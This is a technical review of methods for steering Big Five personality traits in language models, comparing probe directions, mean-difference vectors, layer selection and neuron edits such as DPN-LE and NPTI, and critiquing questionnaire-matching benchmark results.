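PAS chooses heads by probe accuracy, which is a weak point. If a probe only has to separate samples ending in "Yes" from samples ending in "No", it can succeed by detecting that one word. Blas and colleagues found this problem with similar prompts, though they recorded the residual stream instead of individual heads. Across 14 models and several sets of psychological traits, their probes reached perfect accuracy on unseen examples in every case when the recorded text was "Yes" or "No", but in only 0.6% of cases when it was the personality statement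 itself. If PAS's probes use the same shortcut, the selected heads may represent agreement in general, which could help on a questionnaire more than in conversation. This might be one reason for PAS's low PersonalityBench score in Deng and colleagues' tests.

### Choosing the layer

Most researchers pick a middle layer so that later layers can still build on the change, which also seems to be a reason to edit neurons there. Beyond that, they agree on little. Bas and Novak used layer 15 of 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, relying on earlier work, while *Persona Vectors in Games* focuses on layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B because the effects there were stable. Feng and colleagues tested the layers and used the most effective one.

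Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, argue that using a fixed layer is a mistake because the most responsive layer depends on the model, the trait and the prompt. They compute mean differences from the last token of each BIG5-CHAT reply and combine the vectors from different layers into one direction per trait, giving more weight to layers that separate the trait's poles well. To remove noise, they project the five directions onto a smaller set of shared dimensions. Three dimensions account for 93% to 96% of the variation among the five directions.

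Their hybrid method applies this direction at two layers. To find the first one, they take neutral prompts and add a tiny amount of the vector at each layer in turn. For each layer they measure how much the probabilities of the next token change, in three ways: the straight-line distance between the old and new probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL = Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁)

where p₀ is a token's probability before the push and p₁ its probability after it, and the share of prompts on which the most likely token changes. A weighted sum of the three gives a score, and the layer with the highest score becomes the fixed layer for that trait. The second layer depends on the prompt. It is the one at which steering changes the model's raw token scores most for that particular input. The fixed layer gets 80% of the weight and the prompt-specific layer 20%.

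These measurements don't show whether the output moves toward the trait, so a layer where any disturbance scrambles the next word would score well. Bhandari and colleagues separately check whether a positive push makes sample replies more like the high pole, but they do this too late to affect the choice of the fixed layer.

A judge model rated the answers to questionnaire items on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the difference between high-pole and low-pole ratings for the hybrid and for each of its parts.

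| Trait | LLaMA-3-8B: hybrid / fixed only / prompt-specific only | Gemma-3-4B: hybrid / fixed only / prompt-specific only |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.20 / 1.05 / 0.10 | 2.8 / 2.3 / 1.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.80 / 1.34 / 1.50 | 2.3 / 1.8 / 1.7 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 / 1.50 / 1.40 | 3.5 / 2.6 / 2.2 |
| Agreeableness | 3.20 / 1.72 / 1.70 | 2.7 / 1.5 / 0.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.00 / 1.75 / 0.20 | 2.7 / 2.1 / 1.9 |
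| Average | 2.64 / 1.47 / 0.98 | 2.8 / 2.06 / 1.6 |

(The paper gives the last average as 1.8, but the five values in that column average 1.6.)

The hybrid performed best for every trait on both models, by a wide margin on LLaMA. The size of the gain is strange because the prompt-specific layer achieved almost nothing alone on neuroticism, yet giving it a fifth of the weight raised the separation from 1.75 to 3.00. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the effect of a small push at a sensitive layer grows as the model continues writing. They also report that giving this layer more than 30% of the weight made steering much worse, so the method seems delicate.

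The hybrid steers at two layers, while each of its parts steers at only one, so the comparison doesn't show that adapting to the prompt causes the improvement. A version with two fixed layers, weighted 80 to 20, would separate the two explanations and be simpler to run. It would also help to know whether steering strength was tuned separately for each version.

Combining layers into a single direction is also questionable because, as Blas and colleagues point out, different layers represent information differently. They compute separate vectors for each layer. Bhandari and colleagues' combined direction can still work because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a direction from layer 12 probably keeps some of its meaning at layer 18.

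### Mean differences against probes and ablation

*The Steerable Self*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares activation addition, probe steering and directional ablation on small instruction-tuned Llama models, covering both poles of all five traits. Activation addition, using a mean difference, gave the most consistent response as the strength changed, and at the best layer it raised the judge's ratings by about 25% on average. Probe steering and ablation didn't shift behavior reliably, although all three methods peaked at the same layers.

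In a second, more detailed version of the abstract for *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta reports that agreeableness and extraversion responded best to steering, while neuroticism resisted it in both directions. The abstract also calls activation addition the only method that reliably strengthens and weakens all five traits, which is hard to reconcile with the neuroticism result. The same resistance doesn't seem to occur in other models. Bhandari and colleagues raised LLaMA-3-8B's neuroticism from 1.6 to 4.0 out of 5, though they could hardly lower it because the model was already calm.

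Ablation's failure is weak evidence about the trait directions, because ablating a single direction can't both strengthen and weaken a trait. The failure of probe steering is stronger evidence, because a probe direction has a sign and a strength, like a mean difference.

A larger comparison by Blas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested four kinds of logistic probe and two kinds of mean difference on 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and raised the strength of each until the text stopped being fluent. This avoids a common unfairness, where a method loses because researchers never tried it at the right strength. The data for each pole were 500 short first-person statements, such as "I like to see the best in others". A mean-difference vector taken from the statements themselves beat P² prompts on open answers in 11 of the 14 models.

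However, all four probes were trained on the "Yes" and "No" recordings, because only those gave perfect accuracy. Probes trained on the statements would have been less accurate but might have steered better. The study's fairest comparison of the two kinds of direction is therefore between the probes and the mean difference that also came from "Yes" and "No".

### The 406 fictional characters

Frising and Balcells wanted to capture degrees of a trait rather than just its two extremes. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 characters from films, books and television, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. For each item, the model chose a level of agreement and explained the choice in character. The choices gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as the character's description.

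They then put each description into a prompt with one of ten questions. Some questions invited answers that could show personality, such as a request to describe a difficult decision, and others didn't, such as a question about the primary colors. At every layer, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, its average over the prompt, and its average over the answer. Before fitting the regression, they averaged the recordings of all characters with the same trait score, which made the resulting directions more stable.

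Frising and Balcells showed the model adjectives that psychologists associate with either end of each trait. The directions separated the two groups cleanly, especially in the middle and late layers. This test matters because the fit to the characters proves little. A trait with ten items has at most 41 possible scores, while the model's residual stream has 8,192 entries, so many directions would fit the averages perfectly.

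To test steering, they gave the model ten statements, five introverted and five extraverted, and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. The direction from the prompt average worked well. As α rose, the model switched in steps from introverted statements to extraverted ones. The direction from the answer average was less reliable, and the one from the last token failed, which is the opposite of what Ye and colleagues found for mean differences. Directions from singular-value decomposition, which finds where the recordings vary most and ignores the trait scores, also failed. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky, 2024) had used this technique to study personality. Five of the ten statements were also in the questionnaire used to produce the trait scores, so this was a fairly easy test.

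When the researchers added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering stopped working. The model chose statements that fit the description at every steering strength they tried. They also saw little change in the answers to open questions, though they only read these answers and did not score them. They suggest that plain-language instructions take priority over changes to the residual stream.

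Another possible explanation is that Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, at all layers, whereas Blas and colleagues added theirs at every token of the answer. A vector added at one token can affect later tokens only through attention, so it has to compete with the whole character description and should lose influence as the text grows, as a prompt does in a long conversation. Its effect would be strongest on the first few tokens of the answer, which mostly determine a forced choice between short statements.

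They also kept α at 0.4 or below, because stronger settings produced gibberish. The vector was added at all 80 layers, so its effect accumulated quickly. A larger push at one well-chosen layer might have overcome the description without ruining the text. The experiment shows that a prompt can override this particular edit, but it is weaker evidence that prompts override trait vectors in general. Blas and colleagues found that combining a P² prompt with a mean-difference vector did better than either alone in 13 of their 14 models, though there the prompt and the vector were pushing in the same direction.

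### Why a direction can predict a trait without producing it

A good probe cancels out anything that interferes with reading the trait. The part of its weights that does this makes the probe accurate, but it becomes harmful when the researcher adds the weights to the residual stream.

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, x₁ and x₂. The length of a reply adds the same amount, from 0 to 5 points, to both entries, and this amount is the same on average for extraverted and introverted replies. Extraversion adds 1 more point, but only to x₁. Then x₁ runs from 1 to 6 for extraverted replies and from 0 to 5 for introverted ones, so x₁ alone separates them poorly. The difference x₁ − x₂ is always 1 for extraverted replies and 0 for introverted ones, so the best probe has weights (1, −1).

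The mean difference is (1, 0), because x₂ is the same on average in both groups. Adding it raises x₁ without changing x₂. Adding the probe's weights raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount, which pushes the model toward shorter replies. When both directions are scaled to length 1, adding the probe's weights raises x₁ only 71% as much as adding the mean difference. The probe's weight on x₂ helps the probe detect extraversion, but changing x₂ doesn't make the model more extraverted.

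Real probes lie somewhere between these extremes, and a formula that Sadeghi and Becker use shows how:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (mean difference)

Here Σ is the matrix describing how the entries of the stream vary together among texts with the same label, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a setting the researcher chooses. The formula gives a direction that corrects fully for this variation when λ is close to zero and leaves only the mean difference when λ is very large. In the two-entry example, length has a variance of about 2. Setting λ to 2 gives weights in the proportion 1 to −0.5, and setting it to 20 gives 1 to −0.09.

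Sadeghi and Becker tested the mean difference and 13 values of λ on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared the directions at steering strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. Their concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the results may not carry over exactly to personality. The best probes had accuracy scores of 0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing, while the mean difference scored between 0.60 and 0.89. However, the mean difference was better at steering truthfulness. Probing worked best when λ equaled τ, the average variance of an entry, but that direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness.

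For sentiment, by contrast, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text to find the direction and to steer. Across both concepts, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

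A probe can also go wrong by using directions in the stream that contain information about a trait but that later layers barely use, so pushing along them has little effect on the text. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests this by restricting probes to directions with a large influence on later layers. The restricted probes steered much better, especially from early and middle layers, and often did about as well as mean differences. Their typical accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so most of what made the original probes accurate was also available in directions that affect the output.

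These results explain why the evidence against probes is mixed. A heavily regularized probe has nearly the same direction as a mean difference and should steer like one, while a probe that relies on a shortcut such as the word "Yes" may hardly steer at all. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports good control of several Big Five traits with probe directions, after training each new probe on a residual stream that the earlier vectors had already shifted.

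The two-entry example hides a weakness of the mean difference by assuming that extraverts and introverts write equally long replies. If the extraverted replies were longer on average, the mean difference would include length, and the steered model would be wordier as well as more outgoing. A probe would correct for this, but researchers who use mean differences have to match the texts for length and topic beforehand, as *Persona Non Grata* does.

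## How a neuron edit differs from an added vector

A trait vector is added directly to the residual stream, while a neuron edit changes numbers inside a feed-forward block. The block affects the rest of the model only through what it adds to the stream, so every neuron edit is equivalent to adding a vector there. The feed-forward equation gives that vector's size and direction. It shows that DPN-LE is a kind of trait vector, but NPTI is not, because the vector it adds changes from token to token.

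### DPN-LE as a fixed vector

Neuron i contributes aᵢwᵢ to the stream, its value after the gate times its output row. *SWEET* (2026), which edits weights to stop models from relying on misleading cues, uses the same breakdown. If a researcher changes aᵢ to aᵢ + Δᵢ for a set of neurons, the layer's contribution to the stream changes by

Σ Δᵢwᵢ

This is exact in LLaMA. Gemma 2 rescales each block's output before adding it to the stream, so there the push is rescaled too.

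DPN-LE sets Δᵢ to γsᵢ, where sᵢ is the neuron's high-pole average minus its low-pole average. In each layer it therefore adds

u = γ Σ sᵢwᵢ

with the sum running over the selected neurons. Nothing in this formula depends on the token or the question. A developer could compute u once for each of the 20 edited layers, add it to the stream after the feed-forward block, and get the same text without touching a neuron. Zheng and colleagues distinguish their method from activation steering on the grounds that steering doesn't select neurons. That is a real difference in how they choose the direction, but the edit has the same form, r + αv, with u in place of αv.

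If the sum covered all 14,336 neurons in a layer and γ were 1, u would be a mean difference, equal to the block's average output under high-pole prompts minus its average output under low-pole prompts. DPN-LE keeps about 72 terms of that sum, on average half from neurons with higher values under high-pole prompts and half from neurons with higher values under low-pole prompts. A trait vector measured in the residual stream also includes the outputs of the attention heads and everything that earlier layers added.

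Zheng and colleagues don't report the angle between u and the full mean difference, though it would take little computation. If the angle is small, the 72 neurons approximate the whole block with less computation. If it is large, the selected neurons give a different direction, and it would be useful to know whether that direction works better.

Because u combines 72 rows, it lies in a subspace of at most 72 dimensions, out of the stream's 4,096. This limits which directions the method can choose. Once the search has fixed the values of s, the edit has no independent settings for the 72 rows. In each layer, it moves the stream along a single line, and γ determines how far.

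### NPTI's push varies with the token

Deng and colleagues define a neuron's value before the gate. Write nᵢ for σ(xW₁)ᵢ and gᵢ for the gate (xW₃)ᵢ, so that aᵢ = nᵢgᵢ. (LLaMA's code gives the name "gate" to W₁ instead of W₃, which doesn't affect the algebra.) For neurons of the target pole, NPTI adds a constant Δ to nᵢ, and the stream moves by

Δ · gᵢ · wᵢ

A neuron edit uses the same constant at every token, but the gate's value varies, so the size and even the sign of the edit's effect depend on the token.

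Adding Δ to a neuron that is already active increases its contribution to the stream from nᵢgᵢwᵢ to (nᵢ + Δ)gᵢwᵢ without changing the direction. With the addition of 1.74 from the earlier example, a neuron at 0.3 contributes 6.8 times as much as before, and a neuron at 2 contributes 1.87 times as much. If the neuron was slightly negative, the addition reverses the direction of its contribution and enlarges it.

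The clamp on the opposite pole's neurons also depends on the token. Where nᵢ is positive, the clamp sets it to zero, which changes the stream by −nᵢgᵢwᵢ. It leaves small negative values, down to about −0.28, unchanged, and these can still matter because the gate multiplies them. For example, a neuron at −0.2 with a gate of 3 still adds −0.6wᵢ to the stream.

All of this assumes that the released code applies the edit at the point given in the equations. If the code made the same change after the gate, the additions would form a fixed vector like DPN-LE's. The clamp would leave large negative values unchanged, because a neuron's value has no lower limit after the gate. These would be two different methods, so anyone reimplementing NPTI would need to check which one the code uses.

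IRiS uses NPTI's rule, so its push also depends on the gate.

### A two-neuron example

Suppose a block has only two neurons and the residual stream has two entries. Increasing the first entry makes the text more extraverted, and increasing the second makes it more formal. The neurons' output rows are w₁ = (2, 1) and w₂ = (−1, 1), so neuron 1 increases both qualities, while neuron 2 makes the text less extraverted and more formal. The search has assigned neuron 1 to extraversion and neuron 2 to introversion. The model is writing two tokens, A and B.

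| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 before the gate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gate of neuron 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 before the gate | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Gate of neuron 2 | 1 | 3 |

The developer wants an extraverted model and tries three edits. The first adds the trait vector (1, 0) at strength 1.5. The DPN-LE edit selects only neuron 1 and adds γs = 0.6 to its value after the gate. The NPTI edit adds 0.6 to neuron 1 before the gate and clamps neuron 2.

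| Edit | Change to the stream at token A | Change at token B |
|---|---|---|
| Trait vector | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| DPN-LE | (1.2, 0.6) | (1.2, 0.6) |
| NPTI, addition to neuron 1 | (2.4, 1.2) | (−1.2, −0.6) |
| NPTI, clamp on neuron 2 | (0.4, −0.4) | (0, 0) |
| NPTI, total | (2.8, 0.8) | (−1.2, −0.6) |

At token A, NPTI adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times w₁, and the clamp removes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 times w₂. At token B, the gate of neuron 1 is −1, so NPTI adds −0.6 times w₁. Neuron 2 is already below zero, so the clamp has no effect.

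The trait vector and the DPN-LE edit each make the same change at both tokens. DPN-LE also makes the text more formal, because it can only move the stream along w₁. If it had selected both neurons and changed them by 0.5 and −0.5, the formality would cancel and the edit would add (1.5, 0), which is the trait vector. With enough rows to combine, an edit after the gate can reproduce any vector.

NPTI makes token A much more extraverted and token B less extraverted. It multiplies neuron 1's contribution by 2.2 at both tokens, but at token B that contribution already pointed away from extraversion. NPTI's search can't detect this because it counts how often σ(xW₁) is above zero and ignores the gate. It could therefore select a neuron that is active more often in extraverted answers but whose gate is negative half the time.

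Since NPTI works well, its pushes evidently don't cancel out over an answer. Either each selected neuron's gate mostly keeps the same sign from token to token, or the variation itself is useful. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by replacing each gᵢ in the push with its average over many tokens, ḡᵢ. The additions would then be a fixed vector in each layer, Σ Δᵢḡᵢwᵢ. If the trait scores stayed the same, the variation would not be contributing to them, and a developer could replace that part of NPTI with 32 stored vectors.

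### What the difference could buy

A trait vector is added at the same strength at every token, whether that token is a comma, part of a calculation or the word "party". An edit that passes through the gate is weaker wherever the gate is small, and the gate helps determine what a neuron contributes in a given context. This might let NPTI change the tone of a sentence while interfering less with its grammar. Its high fluency, despite the size of the edit, is consistent with this. However, DPN-LE usually reduces math accuracy less than NPTI does, which suggests the opposite. The two methods also differ in their layers, neurons and strengths, so neither result isolates the effect of the gate.

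However, a neuron edit is harder to predict than an added vector. Doubling γ in DPN-LE doubles the vector it adds in each layer, and changing the sign of γ reverses that vector. NPTI's edits don't scale or reverse this way, because the clamps don't change with γ and an introverted edit raises the neurons that an extraverted edit clamps. A developer also can't inspect the change NPTI makes in advance, since it exists only once there is a token to apply it to.

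Neuron edits also spread over many layers, so no single layer needs a large change. Researchers usually add a trait vector at only one layer, as *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does, but they can add vectors at several layers; Bhandari and colleagues use two. The number of layers is therefore a choice about how to apply a method, not a difference between neurons and vectors.

Spreading an edit over layers can also count the same difference twice. Suppose high-pole prompts raise a value in layer 12 by 1, and this alone raises a value in layer 13 by 0.5. The search records both differences. When the edit adds 1 in layer 12, the value in layer 13 rises by 0.5, and the edit then adds another 0.5. The value in layer 13 therefore rises by 1, twice as much as with the prompts. Over 20 layers, the total change could be much larger than expected from γ = 1. The personality sliders mentioned earlier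 avoid a similar problem by training each new probe on a stream that already contains the earlier vectors, and the same approach would work layer by layer.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering vector into edits of individual components, including the output weights of a single neuron. If a developer adds a small multiple of the trait vector, εv, to row wᵢ, the block's output gains aᵢεv. This addition always lies along v, as in ordinary steering, but its size and sign depend on the neuron's value aᵢ, so it is close to zero when aᵢ is close to zero.

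### Neurons with several functions

The main argument against treating neurons as units is that one neuron usually responds to several different things. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For example, a neuron might respond to party scenes, exclamation marks and error messages in computer code. Raising its activation to make a model extraverted would then also affect how the model writes about software.

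The usual explanation is superposition. A model needs to represent far more features (properties of the text, such as its language, its topic or the speaker's mood) than a layer has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons and letting the directions overlap slightly. Because few of these features are present in any one text, they rarely interfere with each other much.

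For example, three features could share two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart. Extraversion is (1, 0), anxiety is (−0.5, 0.87) and formality is (−0.5, −0.87). To raise anxiety by 1 using neuron 2 alone, a developer has to add 1.15 to it, which lowers formality by 1. Adding a vector along the anxiety direction gives the same rise with a smaller edit, and lowers extraversion and formality by 0.5 each. The vector works better than the neuron edit here because the model stores anxiety as a direction. It still has side effects because three features can't be independent in two dimensions.

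Trait vectors have this problem too. *VIAS* (2026), which steers models toward several values at once, warns that different values can produce nearly parallel vectors, and that reweighting parallel vectors doesn't create a new direction.

Dictionary learning aims to find the features themselves, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each stream vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. *A Coin Flip Per Token* uses one to find the directions that best distinguish a target behavior and merges them into one steering vector. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) cites this research as the case for learned directions over raw neurons, but steers a single coordinate of one feed-forward layer.

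The direct evidence that personality neurons have several functions is mixed. The better evidence is that math accuracy falls after an edit, and that in LLaMA's layer 12 the average neuron passes the effect-size test for more than one trait. Zheng and colleagues also point to their plots, saying that neurons where the high-pole and low-pole clusters overlap relate to both personality and general knowledge. But each point in those plots is a prompt, not a neuron, so the overlap can't show what any neuron does.

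The LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall* describes most feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-2B as polysemantic and says that looking at their activations is usually uninformative. Its writer calls the results highly experimental. The post picks out a small set of neurons by ranking them on the difference in activation between two nearly identical prompts, multiplied by the gradient. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect a chosen output. DPN-LE's search uses only the difference in activation, without the gradient.

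### What a sparse edit can protect

Supporters of neuron editing can still argue that if every neuron has several functions, changing 72 neurons in a layer should disturb fewer functions than changing thousands. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) supports this with results from models that process both images and text. Its method learns a scaling factor for each selected neuron and leaves the original weights unchanged. Scaling a small group of a task's most important neurons, instead of the full top 1%, made the results more stable and reduced unintended effects on other tasks. Personality is a less well-defined target than an image task, so the benefit may not fully carry over.

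The derivation limits this argument because the edit doesn't stay sparse. An output row generally has nonzero values in nearly all 4,096 entries, so changing even one neuron changes almost every entry of the stream vector. Later layers receive a dense vector, as they do with ordinary steering, with no record of how many neurons produced it.

Many different combinations of neurons also produce the same added vector, because each layer has 14,336 neurons whose output vectors lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Two methods could select completely different neurons and still have nearly the same effect on the model.

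The full mean difference includes thousands of small contributions, and a sparse selection could give a cleaner direction by dropping the ones unrelated to the trait. *SWEET* suggests a better selection criterion than the size of the difference. It scores each neuron by how far its output moves the stream along a chosen direction. For a DPN-LE edit, the score would be sᵢ(wᵢ · v̂), where v̂ is the trait vector scaled to length 1. Selecting by this score would account for each neuron's output row and show how much of the trait vector a few neurons can reproduce.

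### Both start from a prompted role

Neuron methods and most trait-vector methods collect their data the same way. The researcher tells the model to play an extravert and an introvert, records how its internal activity differs between the two roles, and later reproduces part of that difference without the instruction. DPN-LE takes its prompt template from NPTI.

The edit therefore reproduces whatever traits the model associates with the role. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an extraverted description, it also became more conscientious and much less neurotic. A vector or a set of neurons estimated from such answers would probably produce the same combination of changes, and no choice of layer or threshold would reveal that lower neuroticism wasn't requested. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their edit depends on how representative the contrasting samples are.

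A neuron edit derived from a prompt contains no information about extraverts beyond what that prompt brought out. If the edit outperforms the prompt, it probably exaggerates the role or applies it more consistently. The edit acts on every token with the same settings, so it shouldn't lose influence as a conversation grows, whereas a personality description at the start can.

*Persona Non Grata* and Blas et al. build trait vectors from statements that the model only reads, so these vectors depend less on role-play. The same kind of text would also work for a neuron search.

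## Results on personality questionnaires

Zhu and colleagues devised the questionnaire test on which researchers have compared the most methods. A model does well on it by answering a questionnaire as a particular real person did. This is a different task from making a model as extraverted or introverted as possible, and some methods that are good at one are poor at the other.

### Matching a real person's answers

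Zhu and colleagues started with questionnaire data collected online from 307,313 volunteers between 1998 and 2019. The volunteers' average age was 25. The data include each volunteer's answers to both the 120-item and the 300-item version of IPIP-NEO. A method may use a person's answers to the 120-item version to adjust the model, which then answers the 300-item version. Zhu and colleagues grouped volunteers with similar answers into 300 clusters and tested the methods only on the person closest to the center of each cluster.

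The items are short statements, such as "worry about things", with five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Each answer gets a score from 1 to 5, which runs the other way for statements that describe the low pole of a trait. The error for one trait is

E = average over people of ( average over items of |model's score − person's score| )

The total is the sum of E over the five traits, so lower is better. Two scores on a 5-point scale can differ by at most 4, which makes 20 the worst possible total. (The preprint gives the maximum per trait as 5, and Zhu and colleagues corrected it to 4 in the conference version.)

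The formula compares answers to individual items, not trait scores. Suppose a person scores 5 on one extraversion item and 1 on another, and the model scores 3 on both. Their extraversion scores are the same, but the error is 2. A model has to predict, for example, that this person likes parties but hates speaking in public, not just that they are moderately extraverted.

### Results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct

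Zheng and colleagues collected the published results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and added their own for DPN-LE. In the table, PPO stands for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model to earn a higher reward.

| Method | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 3.50 |
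| PAS | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 4.41 |
| Few-shot prompt | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 5.96 |
| DPN-LE, weighted | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 6.64 |
| DPN-LE | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 6.75 |
| P² prompt | 1.39 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.68 | 7.03 |
| DPO | 1.54 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.74 | 1.21 | 7.45 |
| PPO | 1.63 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 1.61 | 7.62 |

On every trait, NPTI had the lowest error and PAS the second lowest. A few-shot prompt did much better on a stronger model, with a total error of 4.42 on GPT-4o, almost the same as PAS on the 8B LLaMA. Zheng and colleagues label the GPT-4o column GPT-4, but the original table has GPT-4o.

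A larger model didn't help every method. On LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, the few-shot prompt improved from 5.96 to 5.21, but PAS worsened slightly, from 4.41 to 4.74. The P² prompt scored worse on GPT-4o (7.71) than on either LLaMA model.

Zheng and colleagues credit the NPTI figure to the NPTI paper, but the table it comes from is in the first version of that paper, which Deng and colleagues posted in October 2024, and not in the current one. Deng and colleagues ran only NPTI themselves and copied the other figures from Zhu and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues then copied the whole set without rerunning the NPTI experiment. The best result on this test therefore comes from a single experiment that Deng and colleagues later left out of their paper. The omission doesn't mean the number is wrong. In both versions, they argue that multiple-choice tests are a poor way to evaluate a model's personality,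 so they may have lost interest in this one.

In the first version, Deng and colleagues write that they used each person's scores on the 120 items to guide the neuron edits, but they don't explain in their description of the test how a score of, say, 3.4 determines the strength of an edit. Anyone trying to reproduce the 3.50 would have to work that out.

### Why DPN-LE's result isn't comparable

Unlike DPN-LE, NPTI and PAS both used the person's answers to the 120-item questionnaire. Zheng and colleagues note this under their table, but they still attribute DPN-LE's weaker result to editing so few neurons, saying that their method prioritizes preserving the model's abilities over matching individuals.

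A simpler explanation is that DPN-LE was not given each person's answers. Without any information about a person, there is no way to know whether to make the model more or less extraverted for them. The method can at best find one set of answers that is not too far from anybody's. A fair comparison would give DPN-LE the same 120 answers as PAS and, as in PAS, set a strength for each trait. Without that comparison, the table can't show whether 1,400 neurons are too few to match a person.

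DPN-LE and its weighted variant also have identical errors on four of the five traits. This would be surprising if both edited the model substantially, since the variant weakens most of the additions. The two methods are the same only when the strength γ is zero, which leaves the model unedited. Zheng and colleagues searched extensively for good settings on this test, and may have ended up with very weak edits for those four traits. If so, 6.7 is roughly the error of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct without any personality method.

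### How good is a total of 3.50?

None of the three papers' results tables includes an unedited model or a trivial strategy for comparison, but we can estimate what some trivial strategies would score if we assume that people use the five options equally often.

| Strategy | Average error per item | Total over five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an option at random | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Always choose the middle option | 1.2 | 6.0 |
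| Copy the 120 known answers, choose the middle option for the rest | 0.72 | 3.6 |

The second row is the average of the distances 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which is 1.2. The third row is possible because Zhu and colleagues describe the 300-item questionnaire as a superset of the 120-item one, and Deng and colleagues scored all 300 items. If a person's answers to the shared items are the same in both questionnaires, a method given the 120 answers already has 40% of the answers to the test. Copying them leaves errors only on the other 60%, so the average error is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72.

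These figures are approximate because real people don't use the options equally often. If people preferred the two moderate options, all three totals would be lower. Even so, always choosing the middle option would beat DPN-LE, the P² prompt, DPO and PPO. Copying the known answers, which requires no language model, would do about as well as NPTI and clearly better than PAS.

The test still has some value despite the overlap. NPTI and PAS change a model's internal values so that it gives answers similar to the 120 provided, rather than storing those answers and looking them up, and the same change might carry over to other tasks. But a score on all 300 items overstates how well a method predicts new answers, because it includes the 120 items already used. Reporting the error on the 180 new items alone would fix this. In their conference version, Zhu and colleagues added a second test that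 avoids the overlap, based on a 27-item questionnaire about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The method uses a person's answers to 18 items, and the researchers score it on the other nine.

### Matching a person and exaggerating a trait

The P² prompt's error on this test is twice as large as NPTI's, which seems strange because it did as well as NPTI on the open answers in PersonalityBench. PAS, by contrast, had little effect on PersonalityBench but came second on this test.

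The tests are scored differently. PersonalityBench gives higher scores to extreme answers, while most real people are somewhere in between. Suppose someone scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 on four extraversion items, for an average of 3.5. A prompt describing an outgoing person might move the model in the right direction but too far, so that it scores 5 on all four. Its errors would be 3, 2, 1 and 0, for an average of 1.5, which is a worse match than the average error of 1 for a model that always chose 3.

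This may also be why the P² prompt did worse on GPT-4o than on the 8B LLaMA. Larger models generally respond more strongly to a personality prompt, which improves results when the target is extreme but worsens them otherwise. PAS can avoid overshooting because it tunes its strength to each person.

Most other questionnaire results in this field measure how far a method can push a model towards the extremes of a trait. Li and colleagues report that training on BIG5-CHAT beats simple prompting on BFI and IPIP-NEO, meaning that it produces higher scores when the target is high and lower scores when it is low. A model that scored 5 on every extraversion item would fully succeed by this standard, but it would be useless for simulating nearly any real survey respondent.

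### Control vectors and real personality profiles

A smaller study from Kyoto University, *Shaping Personality of Large Language Models* (Huang, Saxena and Zhao, 2025), compares added vectors with prompts on Mistral-7B. It uses 200 real profiles from a public collection of more than a million online test results. The method receives the five trait scores it has to reproduce, so it doesn't have to predict anything about the person. The difficulty is setting all five traits to the right level at once.

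They built a control vector for each trait from pairs of opposite adjectives. For the pair "friendly" and "unfriendly", for example, they told the model to complete a sentence while acting like an "extremely" friendly person or an "extremely" unfriendly one. They recorded the difference between the model's hidden states at layer 15 under the two prompts, over 582 sentence openings, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of these differences. The vector for a trait combines the directions for its adjectives.

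To learn what the vectors do, they added 200 random mixtures of the five to the model and gave it a 50-item questionnaire each time. They then fitted a linear model for each trait score s:

s = b + c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + c₄w₄ + c₅w₅

Here the c's are the strengths of the five vectors, each w is the effect of one vector on this trait, and b is the score with no vector added. They solved the five equations for the strengths that would give a target profile. Suppose one unit of the extraversion vector raises extraversion by 0.4 and agreeableness by 0.2, and one unit of the agreeableness vector raises only agreeableness, by 0.4. To raise extraversion by 0.8 and keep agreeableness unchanged, a developer would add 2 units of the first vector and subtract 1 unit of the second.

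The baseline used graded adjectives from Serapio-García and colleagues, such as "a bit talkative". The table shows the average distance between the model's trait score and the person's, both on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Trait | Prompts | Control vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.538 | 0.283 |
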